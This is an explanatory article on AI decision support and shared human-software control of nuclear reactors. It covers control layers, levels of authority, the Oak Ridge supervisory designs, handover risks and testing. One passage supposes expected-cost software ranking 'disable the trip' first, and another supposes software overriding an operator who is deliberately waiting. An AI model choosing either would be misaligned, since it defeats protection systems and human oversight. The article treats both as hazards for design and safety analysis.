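# AI Decision Support in the Shared Human and Automatic Control of Nuclear Reactors, and How to Test It

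## How a reactor is controlled and where decision software would act

AI decision support for nuclear reactors is software that diagnoses the condition of a plant, compares possible responses and advises the people in the control room. In more ambitious designs, it also starts the response itself. Automatic equipment already holds power, pressure and water level near their set values, and separate equipment shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit. Licensed operators make most of the decisions, including what has gone wrong, which procedure fits, and whether to reduce power or shut down. AI software would support or take over some of those decisions. Whether a plant could rely on it depends mostly on testing, and understanding the tests requires some knowledge of what operators and automatic equipment already do.

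### What changes the power of a reactor

A reactor gets its heat from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atom, usually uranium. Each fission frees two or three more neutrons, and how the reactor's power changes depends on how many of those split another atom. Engineers express this as the multiplication factor, k, the ratio of fission neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before. At k = 1 the power is steady; above 1 it rises, and below 1 it falls. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from that balance.

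The three main ways operators change k are by moving control rods, adjusting the boron in the cooling water and changing the coolant flow. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers reactivity and drawing them out raises it. Dissolved boron also absorbs neutrons, evenly throughout the core. Operators use it routinely in pressurized water reactors, where the water stays liquid under high pressure and heats a second circuit that produces steam for the turbine. Coolant flow affects power most in boiling water reactors, where the water turns to steam inside the core. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily than fast ones. Faster pumping sweeps out steam bubbles, which leaves more water between the fuel rods and raises the power. In a pressurized water reactor, the flow serves to remove heat, and the pumps normally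 run at one speed.

Pressurized water reactors also regulate themselves to a degree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's plants and their operators, publishes training manuals on the main designs. According to NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, one degree Fahrenheit of warming at 500°F removes 17 hundred-thousandths of reactivity if the water holds no boron, because warmer water is thinner and slows fewer neutrons. With 500 parts per million of boron the loss is only 8, since some of the boron leaves the core with the expanding water, and above about 1,400 parts per million warming adds reactivity. (The fuel's own response to heat always lowers reactivity, and it is strong enough to keep the reactor stable.)

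Operators of such a plant therefore set its power at the turbine. When they open the steam valves, the turbine draws more heat, the coolant cools, reactivity rises and the reactor's power climbs until it matches the load. The operators then use control rods and boron to return the coolant to its intended temperature.

These effects work at very different speeds. A sudden shutdown cools the fuel and water, which adds reactivity, and the NRC warns that boron is too slow to cancel it. The rods must be able to cancel it alone, so operators keep them above a minimum height during normal operation. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, acts over hours. It peaks eight or nine hours after a shutdown and is almost gone after about three days. A crew that restarts near the peak has to pull the rods farther out than usual, then allow for the reactivity that returns as the xenon burns away.

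Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. *Reactor Operation*, a training text, states that this decay heat is always present after a reactor has run. Textbook values are 6 or 7 percent of full power in the first moments after shutdown and around 1 percent a few hours later, which is still tens of megawatts in a large reactor. When Unit 1 of the North Anna plant in Virginia shut down automatically from 74 percent power in October 2025, all its control rods went fully in. The auxiliary feedwater pumps then started, and relief valves on the steam generators were removing the decay heat, according to the owner's notice in NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 21, 2025* (2025).

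### Three layers of control

The automatic control system is the layer that runs continuously. Each controller measures a quantity, compares it with a set value and adjusts equipment to reduce the difference. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* describes a typical example, the control of water level in a steam generator, the vessel where water in the second circuit boils. The controller measures the water level, the steam flow out and the feedwater flow in, then adjusts the feedwater flow to keep the level at its set value.

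The protection system acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, and its main action is a rapid shutdown called a trip, or scram. The protection chapter of NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes the trip for high pressure. Four channels each compare their own reading with a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch. If any two readings exceed it, a logic circuit opens the breakers that feed the rod drives, which cuts their power and lets the rods fall into the core. Two separate logic trains do this in parallel, and either can trip the reactor alone. The most likely failure, a loss of input power, leaves the system in a safe or at least acceptable state. The control system receives some measurements from the protection channels through isolation amplifiers, which pass signals in that direction only, so a short circuit on the control side cannot disable a trip.

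The crew sits above these two layers, and its members hold licences that carry their own legal duties. Operators watch alarms and displays, change set values, start and stop equipment, and can trip the reactor by hand at any time. They rarely improvise and usually follow written procedures. Alarm response procedures cover single alarms, and emergency operating procedures give the steps and decision points to follow after a serious disturbance.

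### Losing a coolant pump

A pump failure involves all three layers. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* calculates one in detail for the EPR, a large pressurized water reactor with four coolant loops and a pump in each. A fault in the motor or its electrical supply stops one pump. Flow in that loop falls, flow in the other three rises, and the total flow through the core drops while the power hardly changes. The danger is that a film of steam could form on the fuel rods and insulate them from the water. Pressure rises, and the automatic control system responds by spraying cooler water. When flow in the affected loop falls to a very low limit, the protection system trips the reactor and, one second later, the turbine. Relief valves and emergency feedwater then remove the decay heat, and the plant remains stable until an operator begins a normal cooldown.

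The analysts gave no credit for operator action. They also left out an earlier partial trip because the equipment behind it is not safety-grade. They assumed a pump that slows down faster than the real one, a late trip, the most effective rod stuck out of the core, and a loss of outside power that stops the remaining pumps. Even with these pessimistic assumptions, the calculation shows no fuel damage. A seized pump rotor is worse. Flow in that loop reverses within two seconds, too fast for advice from a person or a machine to help. The trip comes too late to prevent the steam film, and the analysts conservatively predict that fuel cladding fails in 8 percent of the core.

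Decision software has more to do at low power. In the Westinghouse design that the NRC describes, a loop has low flow when two of its three channels read below 90 percent of normal. Low flow in one loop trips the reactor directly only above 39 percent power. Between 10 and 39 percent, a trip requires low flow in two loops. An operator examination question, reproduced in *Q1 — RCS Low Flow / P-7 and P-8 Logic*, puts Unit 2 of the Salem plant in New Jersey at 25 percent power, with the three channels of one loop at 89, 89 and 92 percent. The reactor will not trip automatically, and the correct response is to trip it by hand, stop that loop's pump and enter the emergency procedure for a reactor trip.

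Comparing each reading with 90 percent, counting the low channels and checking the power against 39 percent are calculations that a few lines of ordinary code could do. Tripping the reactor, stopping the pump and moving to the emergency procedure are rule-following, since the alarm procedure prescribes them once the condition holds. The decisions around these steps require judgement. Someone has to decide whether the flow has really fallen or the instruments have drifted, and whether the problem is limited to the pump or is an early sign of a failing electrical supply. After the trip, someone has to decide how soon to cool the plant down and when it is fit to restart.

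In real events, the layers of control interact in a less orderly way than in the calculation. In September 2025, both recirculation pumps of a boiling water reactor stopped during a turbine test at 70 percent power. NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 13, 2025* (2025) records that operators tripped the reactor by hand and that isolation valves closed automatically when the water level reached their limit. NRC's *ANO-1 Partial Loss of Flow* examines an event at Arkansas Nuclear One in which a partial loss of flow overcooled the reactor coolant system and sent water backwards into emergency injection lines outside the reactor building. In such events, crews need to notice that the plant has left the expected sequence.

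Deciding whether to stop the pumps that are still running is harder. Stopping them all reduces the loss of coolant through a small break, but if pressure is falling for another reason, such as a broken steam line, it is better to keep some running. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, NRC considered whether the pumps should trip automatically. In NRC's *Implementation of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5, "Automatic Trip of Reactor Coolant Pumps"* (1985), its staff accepted the plant owners' methods for justifying a manual trip. Crews have criteria for when to stop the pumps, but they apply those criteria themselves. Whether this action is automatic or manual is a design decision, and the owners had to justify theirs.

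Sacit Cetiner and Pradeep Ramuhalli of Oak Ridge National Laboratory define decision-making as choosing a preferred option or course of action from a set of alternatives by some criteria (*Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, 2019). An operator-level decision is one that control-room staff normally make, such as what is wrong, which procedure applies or whether to reduce power. A decision-support system is software that diagnoses the plant's condition, compares possible actions and advises the operator. In composite control, human operators, decision software and automatic control systems share control of one reactor, and a separate protection system serves as a backstop to all of them.

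### How much authority the software has

"AI in the control room" can mean anything from a better display to a machine that trips the reactor. The table distinguishes five levels of authority and applies them to the Salem case, in which one loop had low flow while the reactor was at 25 percent power.

| Level of authority | What the software does | If the crew does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Information display | Shows the three readings and marks the two below 90 percent | The reactor keeps running |
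| Advice | Recommends a manual trip and names the procedure | The reactor keeps running |
| Action after approval | Prepares the trip command and sends it once an operator confirms | The reactor keeps running |
| Action with a human veto | Announces a trip and carries it out after a delay unless an operator stops it | The reactor trips |
| Unsupervised action | Trips the reactor and reports that it has done so | The reactor trips |

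The large step is from requiring the crew's approval to letting the software act unless the crew vetoes it. Up to the approval level, a crew that is busy or unsure leaves the plant as it was, and the main worry is a missed recommendation. Under a veto arrangement, a mistaken command goes through unless someone catches it in time. One system can use different levels for different actions. A designer might allow a veto arrangement for reducing power, where an error mostly loses electricity output, and only advice for a restart.

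The protection system already acts without supervision. Its rules are few and fixed, so technicians can test them by feeding in a false signal and checking that the right relay opens. Software that weighs dozens of measurements against each other is harder to test this way because there are many more cases to check.

### Simulators, digital twins and two kinds of AI

A simulator is a computer model that calculates how a plant would respond to a fault or a command. The EPR analysts used a code named S-RELAP5, which has no control room, to compute flows, pressures and temperatures during the pump failure. A full-scope simulator adds a replica of the control room, where crews train and take examinations. Simulators also allow closed-loop tests, in which the software's decisions change the simulated plant and the software must then deal with the result. A simulator can show only what its modellers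 put in, so the backward flow at Arkansas Nuclear One could appear only in a model that included the connection through which it ran.

A digital twin is a model of one particular plant that is updated with measurements from that plant. An ordinary simulation starts from a state that someone has chosen, whereas the twin starts from the plant's current state, including a worn pump or the present boron concentration. Operators or software can then use the twin to predict what would happen if they stopped that pump in the next minute. The twin can also reveal a fault when the measured flow drifts away from the predicted flow. However, a bad sensor reading can make the twin diverge from the real plant.

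Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, usually working in a simulator, observes the state of the plant, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Over many thousands of attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A program rewarded for holding coolant temperature steady learns to do so, but it may wear out the valves if the designer forgot to penalize wear. The policy may also fail in conditions that the simulator never produced, a difference between training and use called a distribution shift.

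A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and on its own it only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop and connecting it to tools, so that it can request a flow reading, search the procedures or run a simulation, then use the result to choose the next step. Agents are attractive for control rooms because emergency procedures, alarm descriptions and shift logs are all text, and because an agent can take in a situation for which nobody wrote a dedicated program. But training rewards likely text, so a wrong diagnosis can be written as fluently as a right one. The model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice.

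### Why wrong advice differs from a faulty controller

A controller fault usually shows up in the measurements. Power Magazine's *Three Mile Island Trips Due to Flow Imbalance in Coolant Pump* reports that after Unit 1 at that plant tripped automatically, everything worked normally except the automatic control of the turbine bypass valves, which did not hold precisely at its set value. An alarm can detect such a gap between the set value and the reading, and an operator who sees it can switch to manual control.

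Advice comes with no set value for the operator to check it against. One wrong answer to the Salem question is that the reactor trips automatically because two of three channels are low in one loop. That would be correct at 60 percent power, but suppose a decision-support system gave the same answer at 25 percent. The channel count, the trip logic and the named procedure would all be right, and the only error would be the missing 39 percent condition. An operator who accepted the advice would wait for a trip that does not happen. People also tend to follow a machine even when other evidence in front of them shows that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

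The barriers that contain a faulty controller do little against bad advice. Isolation amplifiers stop a stray voltage, but advice reaches the plant through the operator, and the equipment carries out a manual command whatever prompted it. The protection system limits some of the damage. Above 39 percent power, the reactor would trip whatever the advice, and other trips, such as the one on high pressure, stay armed below that level. The protection system helps less once the reactor has shut down. If the software then mistakes a small leak for a broken steam line and advises the crew to leave the pumps running, the plant loses coolant faster than it would with the pumps stopped. At a plant with a manual pump trip, the crew that accepted the advice must still decide whether to stop them.

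## Design studies of shared control by people, AI and automatic systems

Before anyone runs decision software, its designers can determine which measurements it uses, which actions it may choose from, how it compares them and how much harm a bad choice could do. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked on these questions for small reactors. *Development of an Automated Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System* (Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2014) describes a series of software modules that turn raw measurements into a command. Later systems, including NAMAC (a decision program built around digital twins) and agents built on language models, keep most of the same steps but carry them out differently.

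### From a sensor reading to a command

Suppose a plant is running at full power on two feedwater pumps, and the outlet pressure of one seems to be falling. If that pump fails, the water level in the steam generators will drop and the reactor may trip.

The software has to check the sensors first, because a falling reading can come from a worn pump or a drifting instrument. A common tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts each measurement from a model of the plant and weighs the prediction against the actual reading. If the pressure reading falls while the flow and motor current still match the model's predictions, the instrument is more likely to be at fault than the pump. In the Oak Ridge design, the software can then replace the bad reading with a calculated value, so the later steps can continue, but they now depend on the model being right.

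The next step is diagnosis, in which the software compares the plant's behaviour with what its models predict for healthy equipment and reports likely causes of any difference, with some degree of confidence. Designers have often taken this step for granted. Basher and Neal (2003), in *Autonomous Control of Nuclear Power Plants*, surveyed two decades of work on automating reactors, including a program by March-Leuba and Wood that retuned a plant's controllers after a component failed. March-Leuba and Wood assumed that other software had already identified the failure.

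After diagnosing a fault, the software lists the actions that the procedures, the operating limits and the available equipment permit. For the sagging pump, these might be continuing at full power, reducing power until the healthy pump can carry the load alone, and shutting down. The software then predicts the effect of each action, usually with a simplified model that runs faster than the plant, and ranks the actions by some measure of merit. Depending on its authority, it advises the crew, asks for their approval or sends the command itself.

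The last step is to compare the result with the prediction. For example, the model might predict that reducing power will lower the pump's motor current by a certain amount within five minutes. If the current does not change, either the diagnosis or the model is wrong, and the software has to start again. The prediction must include a number and a time, because the crew cannot check a prediction like "the situation should improve."

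### The 2014 Oak Ridge design

Cetiner and colleagues considered power stations made up of several small reactors. Staffing such a station according to the number of reactors would make it too expensive to run, so they wanted software to take over routine operator actions and respond when components fail. They called this software a supervisory control system because it sets goals and modes for lower-level controllers and does not move each actuator itself. A master program divides the load among the reactors and turbines, local programs each manage one system, and ordinary feedback controllers operate the valves and pumps.

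The software performs no safety function, may not interfere with safety equipment and may not override an operator's instruction. If it fails to act, the protection system still shuts the plant down on its own. This allowed the designers to define risk as the probability that the plant will reach a limit at which safety equipment starts, rather than as a possible release of radioactive material, as in a conventional nuclear risk assessment. The software is meant to keep the plant away from those limits.

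The simplest way to program such a system is with a decision table, in which engineers write down the right response to every failure in advance. But the table grows quickly if it has to cover several components being out of order at once, because there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k components out of n. The risk assessment for the AP600, a Westinghouse reactor design, modelled 1,341 component failures. A table that also covered one failed component with another out for maintenance would need about 900,000 rules, and covering every set of three would take about 400 million. Covering different power levels would multiply the number again.

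Cetiner and colleagues replaced the table with a calculation that the software repeats whenever something changes. The calculation uses two kinds of diagram from conventional risk assessment, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of feedwater flow, and traces it down through AND and OR gates to the component failures that could cause it. Each component has a failure probability, roughly λt for a failure rate λ over a time t. If the component has already failed, the software sets the probability to 1. An event tree starts from a disturbance and splits at each later success or failure, so each path is one possible course of events. The fault trees supply the probabilities at the splits.

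Each path that ends in continued operation contains something the plant can do, so the Oak Ridge software follows these paths instead of the paths to damage that risk analysts normally follow. The team demonstrated it on a small flow loop with a main valve, A, and a closed bypass valve, B. When they entered the failure of Valve A, the software set that valve's failure probability to 1, recalculated the trees, found the branch where Valve A appeared and moved to the next branch, which depended on Valve B. It then converted the fault tree entry "Valve B fails" into the option "Open Valve B" and gave that option a probability of success of essentially 1.

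In the full design, the options then go through deterministic checks, which are fixed rules without probabilities. An option must follow the operating procedures, stay inside the operating limits and leave enough margin to the equipment's limits. Rules can also reflect the plant's purpose, such as supplying the grid. If the water leaving the core is too hot, inserting control rods has a large, quick effect and may be the surest way to avoid a trip. Changing the speed of a feedwater pump has a smaller, slower effect, but if it is also good enough, a rule to keep supplying the grid would favour it. The software would rank the remaining options by utility theory, which assigns each outcome a numerical value and prefers the option with the highest expected value. Before issuing a command, it would test the top option in a simplified plant model and send it back for reconsideration if the result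 was poor.

The demonstration covered a small part of this. The software had only one option, so it had nothing to rank, and the team had not yet built the deterministic checks or the utility calculation. The team injected the fault themselves, so the software did not diagnose anything. The probability of success came from the failure rate of Valve B, so it describes whether the valve will open, not whether the bypass will carry enough water. That would require physical models, which the team left for later. The team did establish that software can update a risk model after a failure and use it to identify a possible response without help from an operator.

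### Ranking by expected cost

An invented example shows how the missing ranking step could work for the sagging pump. In this example, an unplanned trip costs 500 units, counting lost output and wear on the plant. The expected cost of an action is its certain cost plus 500 times the probability of a trip. Continuing at full power has no certain cost but carries a 20 percent risk of a trip. Reducing power costs 30 units of lost output and leaves a 3 percent risk. An orderly shutdown costs 100 units and removes the risk.

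| Action | Certain cost | Trip risk if the pump is failing | Expected cost if the pump is failing | Expected cost if only the sensor is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full power | 0 | 20% | 100 | 0 |
| Reduce power | 30 | 3% | 45 | 30 |
| Shut down | 100 | 0% | 100 | 100 |

If the pump is failing, reducing power is the best choice by a wide margin, but this result is fairly sensitive to the risk estimate. Continuing would cost less than 45 units if its trip risk were below 9 percent, and an estimate for a worn pump could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

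Suppose a fourth action is to stay at full power and disable the trip that the falling water level would set off, at a cost of 10 units of staff time. A trip can no longer occur, so the expected cost is 10 and the worst action ranks first. Including the cost of an accident does not reliably fix the ranking. If an accident costs 10 million units and has a one-in-a-million chance, it adds 10 units, and disabling the trip still ranks first at 20. A high enough accident cost would change the order, but the safety of the plant would then depend on two numbers that nobody knows well. The software should therefore remove any option that breaks a safety limit before it ranks the rest. If the limits require a shutdown, the software should recommend it, even though the expected cost of reducing power is 55 units lower.

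Carmakers faced the same problem. Cetiner and Ramuhalli, whose 2019 study reviewed other industries before turning to reactors, describe a BMW automated driving system that uses a utility calculation to propose lane changes and fixed rules to reject any that are not feasible. Methods that used probabilities to control the manoeuvre directly had sometimes broken traffic rules. BMW's system applies its rules after the proposal, but a high utility score still cannot override them.

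Even after unsafe options are excluded, a wrong diagnosis can lead the software to rank the remaining options incorrectly. If the sensor is faulty and the pump is healthy, there is no added risk of a trip, and continuing at full power has an expected loss of zero. If the pump is failing, the readings are the same but a different action is best. Software that diagnoses a pump failure when only the sensor is faulty causes an unnecessary loss of 30 units. If it instead mistakes a failing pump for a faulty sensor, the expected loss is 100 units, which is 55 more than the 45 that was possible.

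It can do better by keeping both explanations open. Let p be the probability that the pump is failing. Continuing then costs 100p on average and reducing power costs 30 + 15p, so the two are equal when p is about 0.35. Above that, the crew should reduce power even if a faulty sensor is still the likelier explanation, as it is at p = 0.4. The same arithmetic puts a value on checking. At p = 0.5 the best immediate choice is to reduce power, for 37.5 units. If a technician could first find out for certain which explanation is true, the average cost would fall to 22.5, so the check is worth up to 15 units, provided the pump survives the wait. (Scores that judge a decision by more than its cost need separate treatment.)

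### Why the 2019 study chose finite-state machines

Engineers can describe planning under this kind of uncertainty as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the software tracks the probability of every state the plant might be in and looks for the action with the best long-run value. Cetiner and Ramuhalli judged exact solutions impractical for any reasonable number of states, sensors and actuators. They were planning the controls of the Transformational Challenge Reactor, a small helium-cooled reactor with a 3D-printed core. They accepted that methods which search through possible futures give a more realistic picture of a situation, but their schedule was tight and they saw industry's limited use of such methods as a risk to the programme.

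They preferred finite-state machines for the layer that would run start-up, shutdown and changes of power. A finite-state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For example, the event "start pump" moves a pump from off to on. Finite-state machines had a track record in robotics and self-driving cars. They also suit reactor start-up, which already consists of prescribed modes and transitions, and engineers can use their mathematics to test and qualify them. Basher and Neal had long before reported concerns that two alternatives, neural networks and fuzzy logic (a method of control by graded rules), lacked the track record of conventional control and an adequate theory of stability.

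Cetiner and Ramuhalli illustrate the approach with a textbook heating system that has a pump, a valve and a controller. The pump has two states, the valve has four (closed, open, stuck closed and stuck open), and the controller has four, one for each stage of its sequence. That makes 32 combinations, of which the system can reach only 12. An engineer can go through all 12 and check whether the system ever gets trapped in a state, cycles through a few states without finishing, or starts a pump before its seals have enough pressure. In this branch of mathematics, a supervisor is a rule that allows or blocks events according to what has happened so far. Designers use it to keep the system out of such states.

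The example also shows that sensors may not reveal a fault. One sensor detects pressure at the pump and another detects flow through the valve. In nine of the 12 states the pump is off, so there is neither pressure nor flow, whether or not the valve is stuck. Starting the pump exposes a valve that is stuck closed, because pressure appears without flow. A valve that is stuck open gives the same readings as one that the controller has opened. The controller stops the pump before it closes the valve, so there is no flow even if the valve stays open, and these two sensors never reveal the fault. A supervisor can block the command to start the pump, but it cannot prevent a valve from sticking.

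Finite-state machines can also run on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits an engineer configures for one task. The chip has no operating system that could interrupt the program, so its timing is predictable, and some versions cannot be reprogrammed, which helps against cyberattack. However, a finite-state machine covers only the situations that its designers wrote into it. Cetiner and Ramuhalli reserved a higher layer for search methods but did not decide what it would contain. Giving up flexibility for predictability and security is sensible for a start-up sequence, but it would be a poor choice for diagnosing unforeseen events, which is the main attraction of AI in a control room.

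### Dividing the work between people and machines

Both Oak Ridge designs start from a decision about which tasks the software should have, which engineers call function allocation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a well-known list of what people and machines each do better. He judged people better at noticing faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases to general rules and exercising judgement, and machines better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. A designer could assign each task by matching it to an entry on the list.

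NRC staff reviewed how this idea has fared in work published since 1983, the date of the main technical basis for the NRC's guidance. Their preprint, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), had not been peer reviewed. They consider the Fitts list a useful baseline but think it never gave designers a systematic way to divide functions in a complex system. In the sagging pump example, diagnosis involves perceiving a pattern, which the list assigns to people, and a good deal of calculation, which it assigns to machines. Designers cannot use the list to decide how to split the task, or what to do when the person and the machine disagree.

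The list is also out of date. Its claim that people have the better long-term memory for large amounts of information was reasonable in 1951. Dickerson and colleagues note that some machines now match or exceed people at tasks once thought uniquely human. A design based on comparisons between people and machines needs revision whenever machines improve.

More fundamentally, assigning each task to either a person or a machine misses the work they share. A computerized procedure can collect the readings and evaluate each step while an operator oversees it. That oversight exists only because the procedure is automated, and a list of separate human and machine abilities does not describe it. Some safety functions need neither an operator nor a pump. For example, water circulating by natural convection can cool a reactor, but a valve left in the wrong position during maintenance can prevent this.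 Dickerson and colleagues found that many of the methods proposed since 1983 are still qualitative and descriptive.

A workable allocation assigns the steps one at a time. For the sagging pump, the software might check the sensors and calculate the costs, the crew might send someone to listen to the pump, and both might assess the diagnosis. The designer still has to specify who has final authority at each step.

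### Where to place authority

Cetiner and Ramuhalli reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. They warn that machine errors become more likely and more serious as automation increases. Three arrangements on this scale deserve closer comparison for reactors.

Software that only gives advice has no connection through which it could move equipment, and designers can prove this from the wiring. This rules out accidents in which the software itself moves equipment, but the crew can still carry out bad advice by hand. It also limits the benefit, because advice is useful only if the crew has time to read it, judge it and act.

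When software carries out steps only after an operator approves them, the crew has less work to do, but how much the approval adds to safety depends on what the operator can check. If the software relies on a faulty pressure sensor and the approval screen shows the same reading, the operator will probably approve the mistake. To catch it, the operator would need independent evidence on the screen, such as the motor current or the flow, and enough time to check it.

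Action inside fixed limits is faster, and the Transformational Challenge Reactor would have worked this way. Its autonomous system could have acted only while the plant was within the trip limits. Once the protection system started a shutdown, interlocks would have cut off the autonomous system until the protection system had finished. This arrangement is considerably easier to analyse because engineers do not need to know how the software reaches its decisions. They can assume that it sends the worst command its limits allow, at the worst moment, and calculate whether the protection system can handle the result, much as the EPR analysts assumed the worst about a failing pump. That makes it the most promising arrangement for software whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect.

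The argument holds only if the protection system is independent. If both systems relied on the same faulty sensor, a single failure could cause the bad command and also prevent the trip. Frequent mistakes matter too, since each one may require the protection system to act. If the protection system failed once in 10,000 demands, software that caused ten extra demands a year would add one unprotected event per thousand years, a large contribution by nuclear standards. Fixed limits on normal operation also offer little guidance on how to cool the reactor down after a trip.

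Cetiner and colleagues proposed varying the software's authority with the state of the plant. In the normal range, the software acts alone and the operator sees only status information. When a quantity starts to drift and sets off an alert, the software acts and then informs the operator. When an alarm goes off, the software chooses an action but waits for approval. The scheme keeps people in charge of the serious decisions, but they have to make them at the worst time, possibly after hours in which they weren't needed.

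### Handover under time pressure

*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, by Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2025), treats the handover of control as the essential test for high levels of automation. They argue that a design in which AI and people share control is acceptable only if control can pass between them, in either direction, at an acceptable risk. Their reasoning is that reactor processes are fast and unforgiving, that narrow AI copes badly with situations outside its training, and that the person who must then step in may not have followed what was happening.

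One study examined the handover of control from software to operator using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for identifying how each control action could cause harm if it is omitted, performed wrongly, mistimed or stopped too soon. The software may fail to detect that conditions are outside the range it can handle, or may detect this but request help too late. The operator may take over unnecessarily, take over before understanding the state of the plant, or begin to take over and not finish. Sensor failures, gaps in the training data, too much or too little trust, and a badly designed display can all cause these errors.

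Their real example is a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One. As they describe it, the operators did not complete a transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. No AI was involved, which suggests that this is a problem with shared control in general.

A handover must allow time for the software to recognize the trouble and for the operator to understand it and act. If these steps take 10, 20 and 10 seconds, the operator would only just meet a 40-second time limit. A designer can gain time by starting the handover earlier. If coolant temperature is rising by a tenth of a degree per second, a 40-second handover has to begin at least four degrees below the temperature limit. Faster changes need a wider margin, but a wider margin brings more false calls for help, and operators then take the calls less seriously.

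For the fastest events, such as the seized coolant pump in the EPR, no margin is wide enough, and only the protection system and the physics of the core can respond. A crew restarting a reactor while xenon decays has hours to take over from the software and ask for a second opinion. Handover is therefore most dangerous when there are tens of seconds to several minutes to act, because a person could still help but may not be ready. In that range, the design should not rely on the operator responding. If nobody has confirmed the takeover by a set time, the software can take a safe default action, such as reducing power, or leave the response to the protection system.

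The claim that handover is the central risk is harder to support. Mascherona and colleagues define the hazard of automation as an inadequate transfer of responsibility, so their analysis partly assumes this conclusion. They did not estimate how often any of their scenarios would occur or apply the analysis to a particular plant. They also say that a handover arises only when control is shared or the machine is in control under supervision. But wrong advice can do harm even when the operator has been in control throughout, as in the Salem example, where a crew might wait for a trip that does not happen. The software and the crew can also share a mistaken diagnosis, in which case the crew would see no reason for a handover.

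The analysis also shows a conflict that designers have to resolve. Mascherona and colleagues count it as unsafe if the machine does not take over from an operator who has become inactive, while the Oak Ridge software may never override an operator's instruction. The two rules are compatible if the operator is incapacitated and gives no instructions. But if the operator is deliberately waiting, perhaps because the readings look suspicious, software that mistakes this for incapacity would act against a considered decision.

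### What analysis leaves open

A proof about a design applies to a model of the plant, which may omit things the real plant contains. In the heating example, the model's valve is closed, open or stuck in one of those positions, but a real valve can also stick halfway and pass a third of the flow. A sensor that reports only "flow" or "no flow" would hide this, and checking all 12 states of the model would not reveal it. Event trees likewise cover only the connections that their analysts drew. Mascherona and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure they have identified every cause of a failed handover.

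Analysis also cannot supply some of the probabilities it needs. Engineers know how often valves fail because many similar valves have been in service for years. A new diagnostic program has no such record, and its error rate will depend on which faults occur and how closely they resemble its training data. In the pump example, the choice depended on whether the probability of a failing pump was above or below 35 percent. A program that reports 60 percent when the true figure is 20 will recommend the wrong action even if its arithmetic is correct. Designers can learn how far to trust its percentages only by comparing many of them with what turned out to be true. The 20 seconds allowed for an operator to understand an alarm is also a guess until someone times real crews. Risk calculations for the operator and the software together need both kinds of measurement.

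Even the speed of the software can remain unknown at the design stage. Cetiner and colleagues intended their risk model to run faster than the plant. The model worked on a loop with two valves, but they left the question of how long the calculations would take for later.

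## Measuring the quality of an operator-level decision

A crew can choose badly and have nothing go wrong. In the sagging pump example, staying at full power on a failing pump carried a 20 percent risk of a trip, and reducing power carried a 3 percent risk. If 100 crews made each choice, about 80 of those who stayed at full power would avoid a trip, compared with about 97 of those who reduced it. A test that scored crews only on whether the reactor kept running would therefore pass most of the crews who chose badly, and would fail about three who chose well.

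Outcome bias, the habit of judging decisions by their results, is a particular problem at a reactor because the automatic control system and the protection system are designed to stop mistakes from becoming accidents. A simulator run that ends with a stable plant is therefore weak evidence that the software chose well.

NRC examiners already allow for this when they test people. Under NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, examiners hold applicants responsible for an error in the simulator even if a crewmate corrects it. If the error concerns a task that matters to safety, the examiners work out what would have happened without the correction. In another part of the test, an applicant can complete a task and still fail it if their answers to follow-up questions reveal a severe lack of understanding.

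### Four reference standards

A tester needs a standard for judging whether a decision was right or wrong. The usual candidates are the plant's outcome, the written procedure, the judgment of an expert panel, and the best action that a simulation finds afterwards. These can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a pump is failing and reduces power, and a technician later finds that only the sensor was faulty. The outcome looks good because the reactor did not trip. The procedure might allow either action, and the experts might disagree. A simulation that includes the true fault would show that the crew gave up 30 units of output unnecessarily.

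Testers can judge a decision by its outcome for the plant, which instruments record and nobody has to interpret. The main weakness of this measure is that luck affects the outcome, but testers can reduce that effect by running the same decision many times in a simulator under slightly different conditions. Repetition doesn't help when someone else's action saves the plant, or when the harm would appear only after the run ends.

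Written procedures are the natural standard for most operator-level decisions, since crews already have to follow them. But a crew can follow every step of the wrong procedure, so the tester must score the choice of procedure separately. Procedures also allow more than one good response, and a tester who accepts only one will mark good decisions as errors. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, note that operators can take many paths to a successful outcome, which makes controlled experiments difficult. Their research programme dealt with this by having a member of its own team act as the senior operator.

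Some events are not covered by the procedures, or make the readings that the procedures depend on unreliable. An NRC publication describes a simulated accident in which a leak of reactor coolant also caused instruments to fail. *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance*, a study by researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, reports on eight crews who worked through five scenarios. Some scenarios were rule-based, meaning that a known rule fit the situation, while others were knowledge-based and required the crew to reason from how the plant works.

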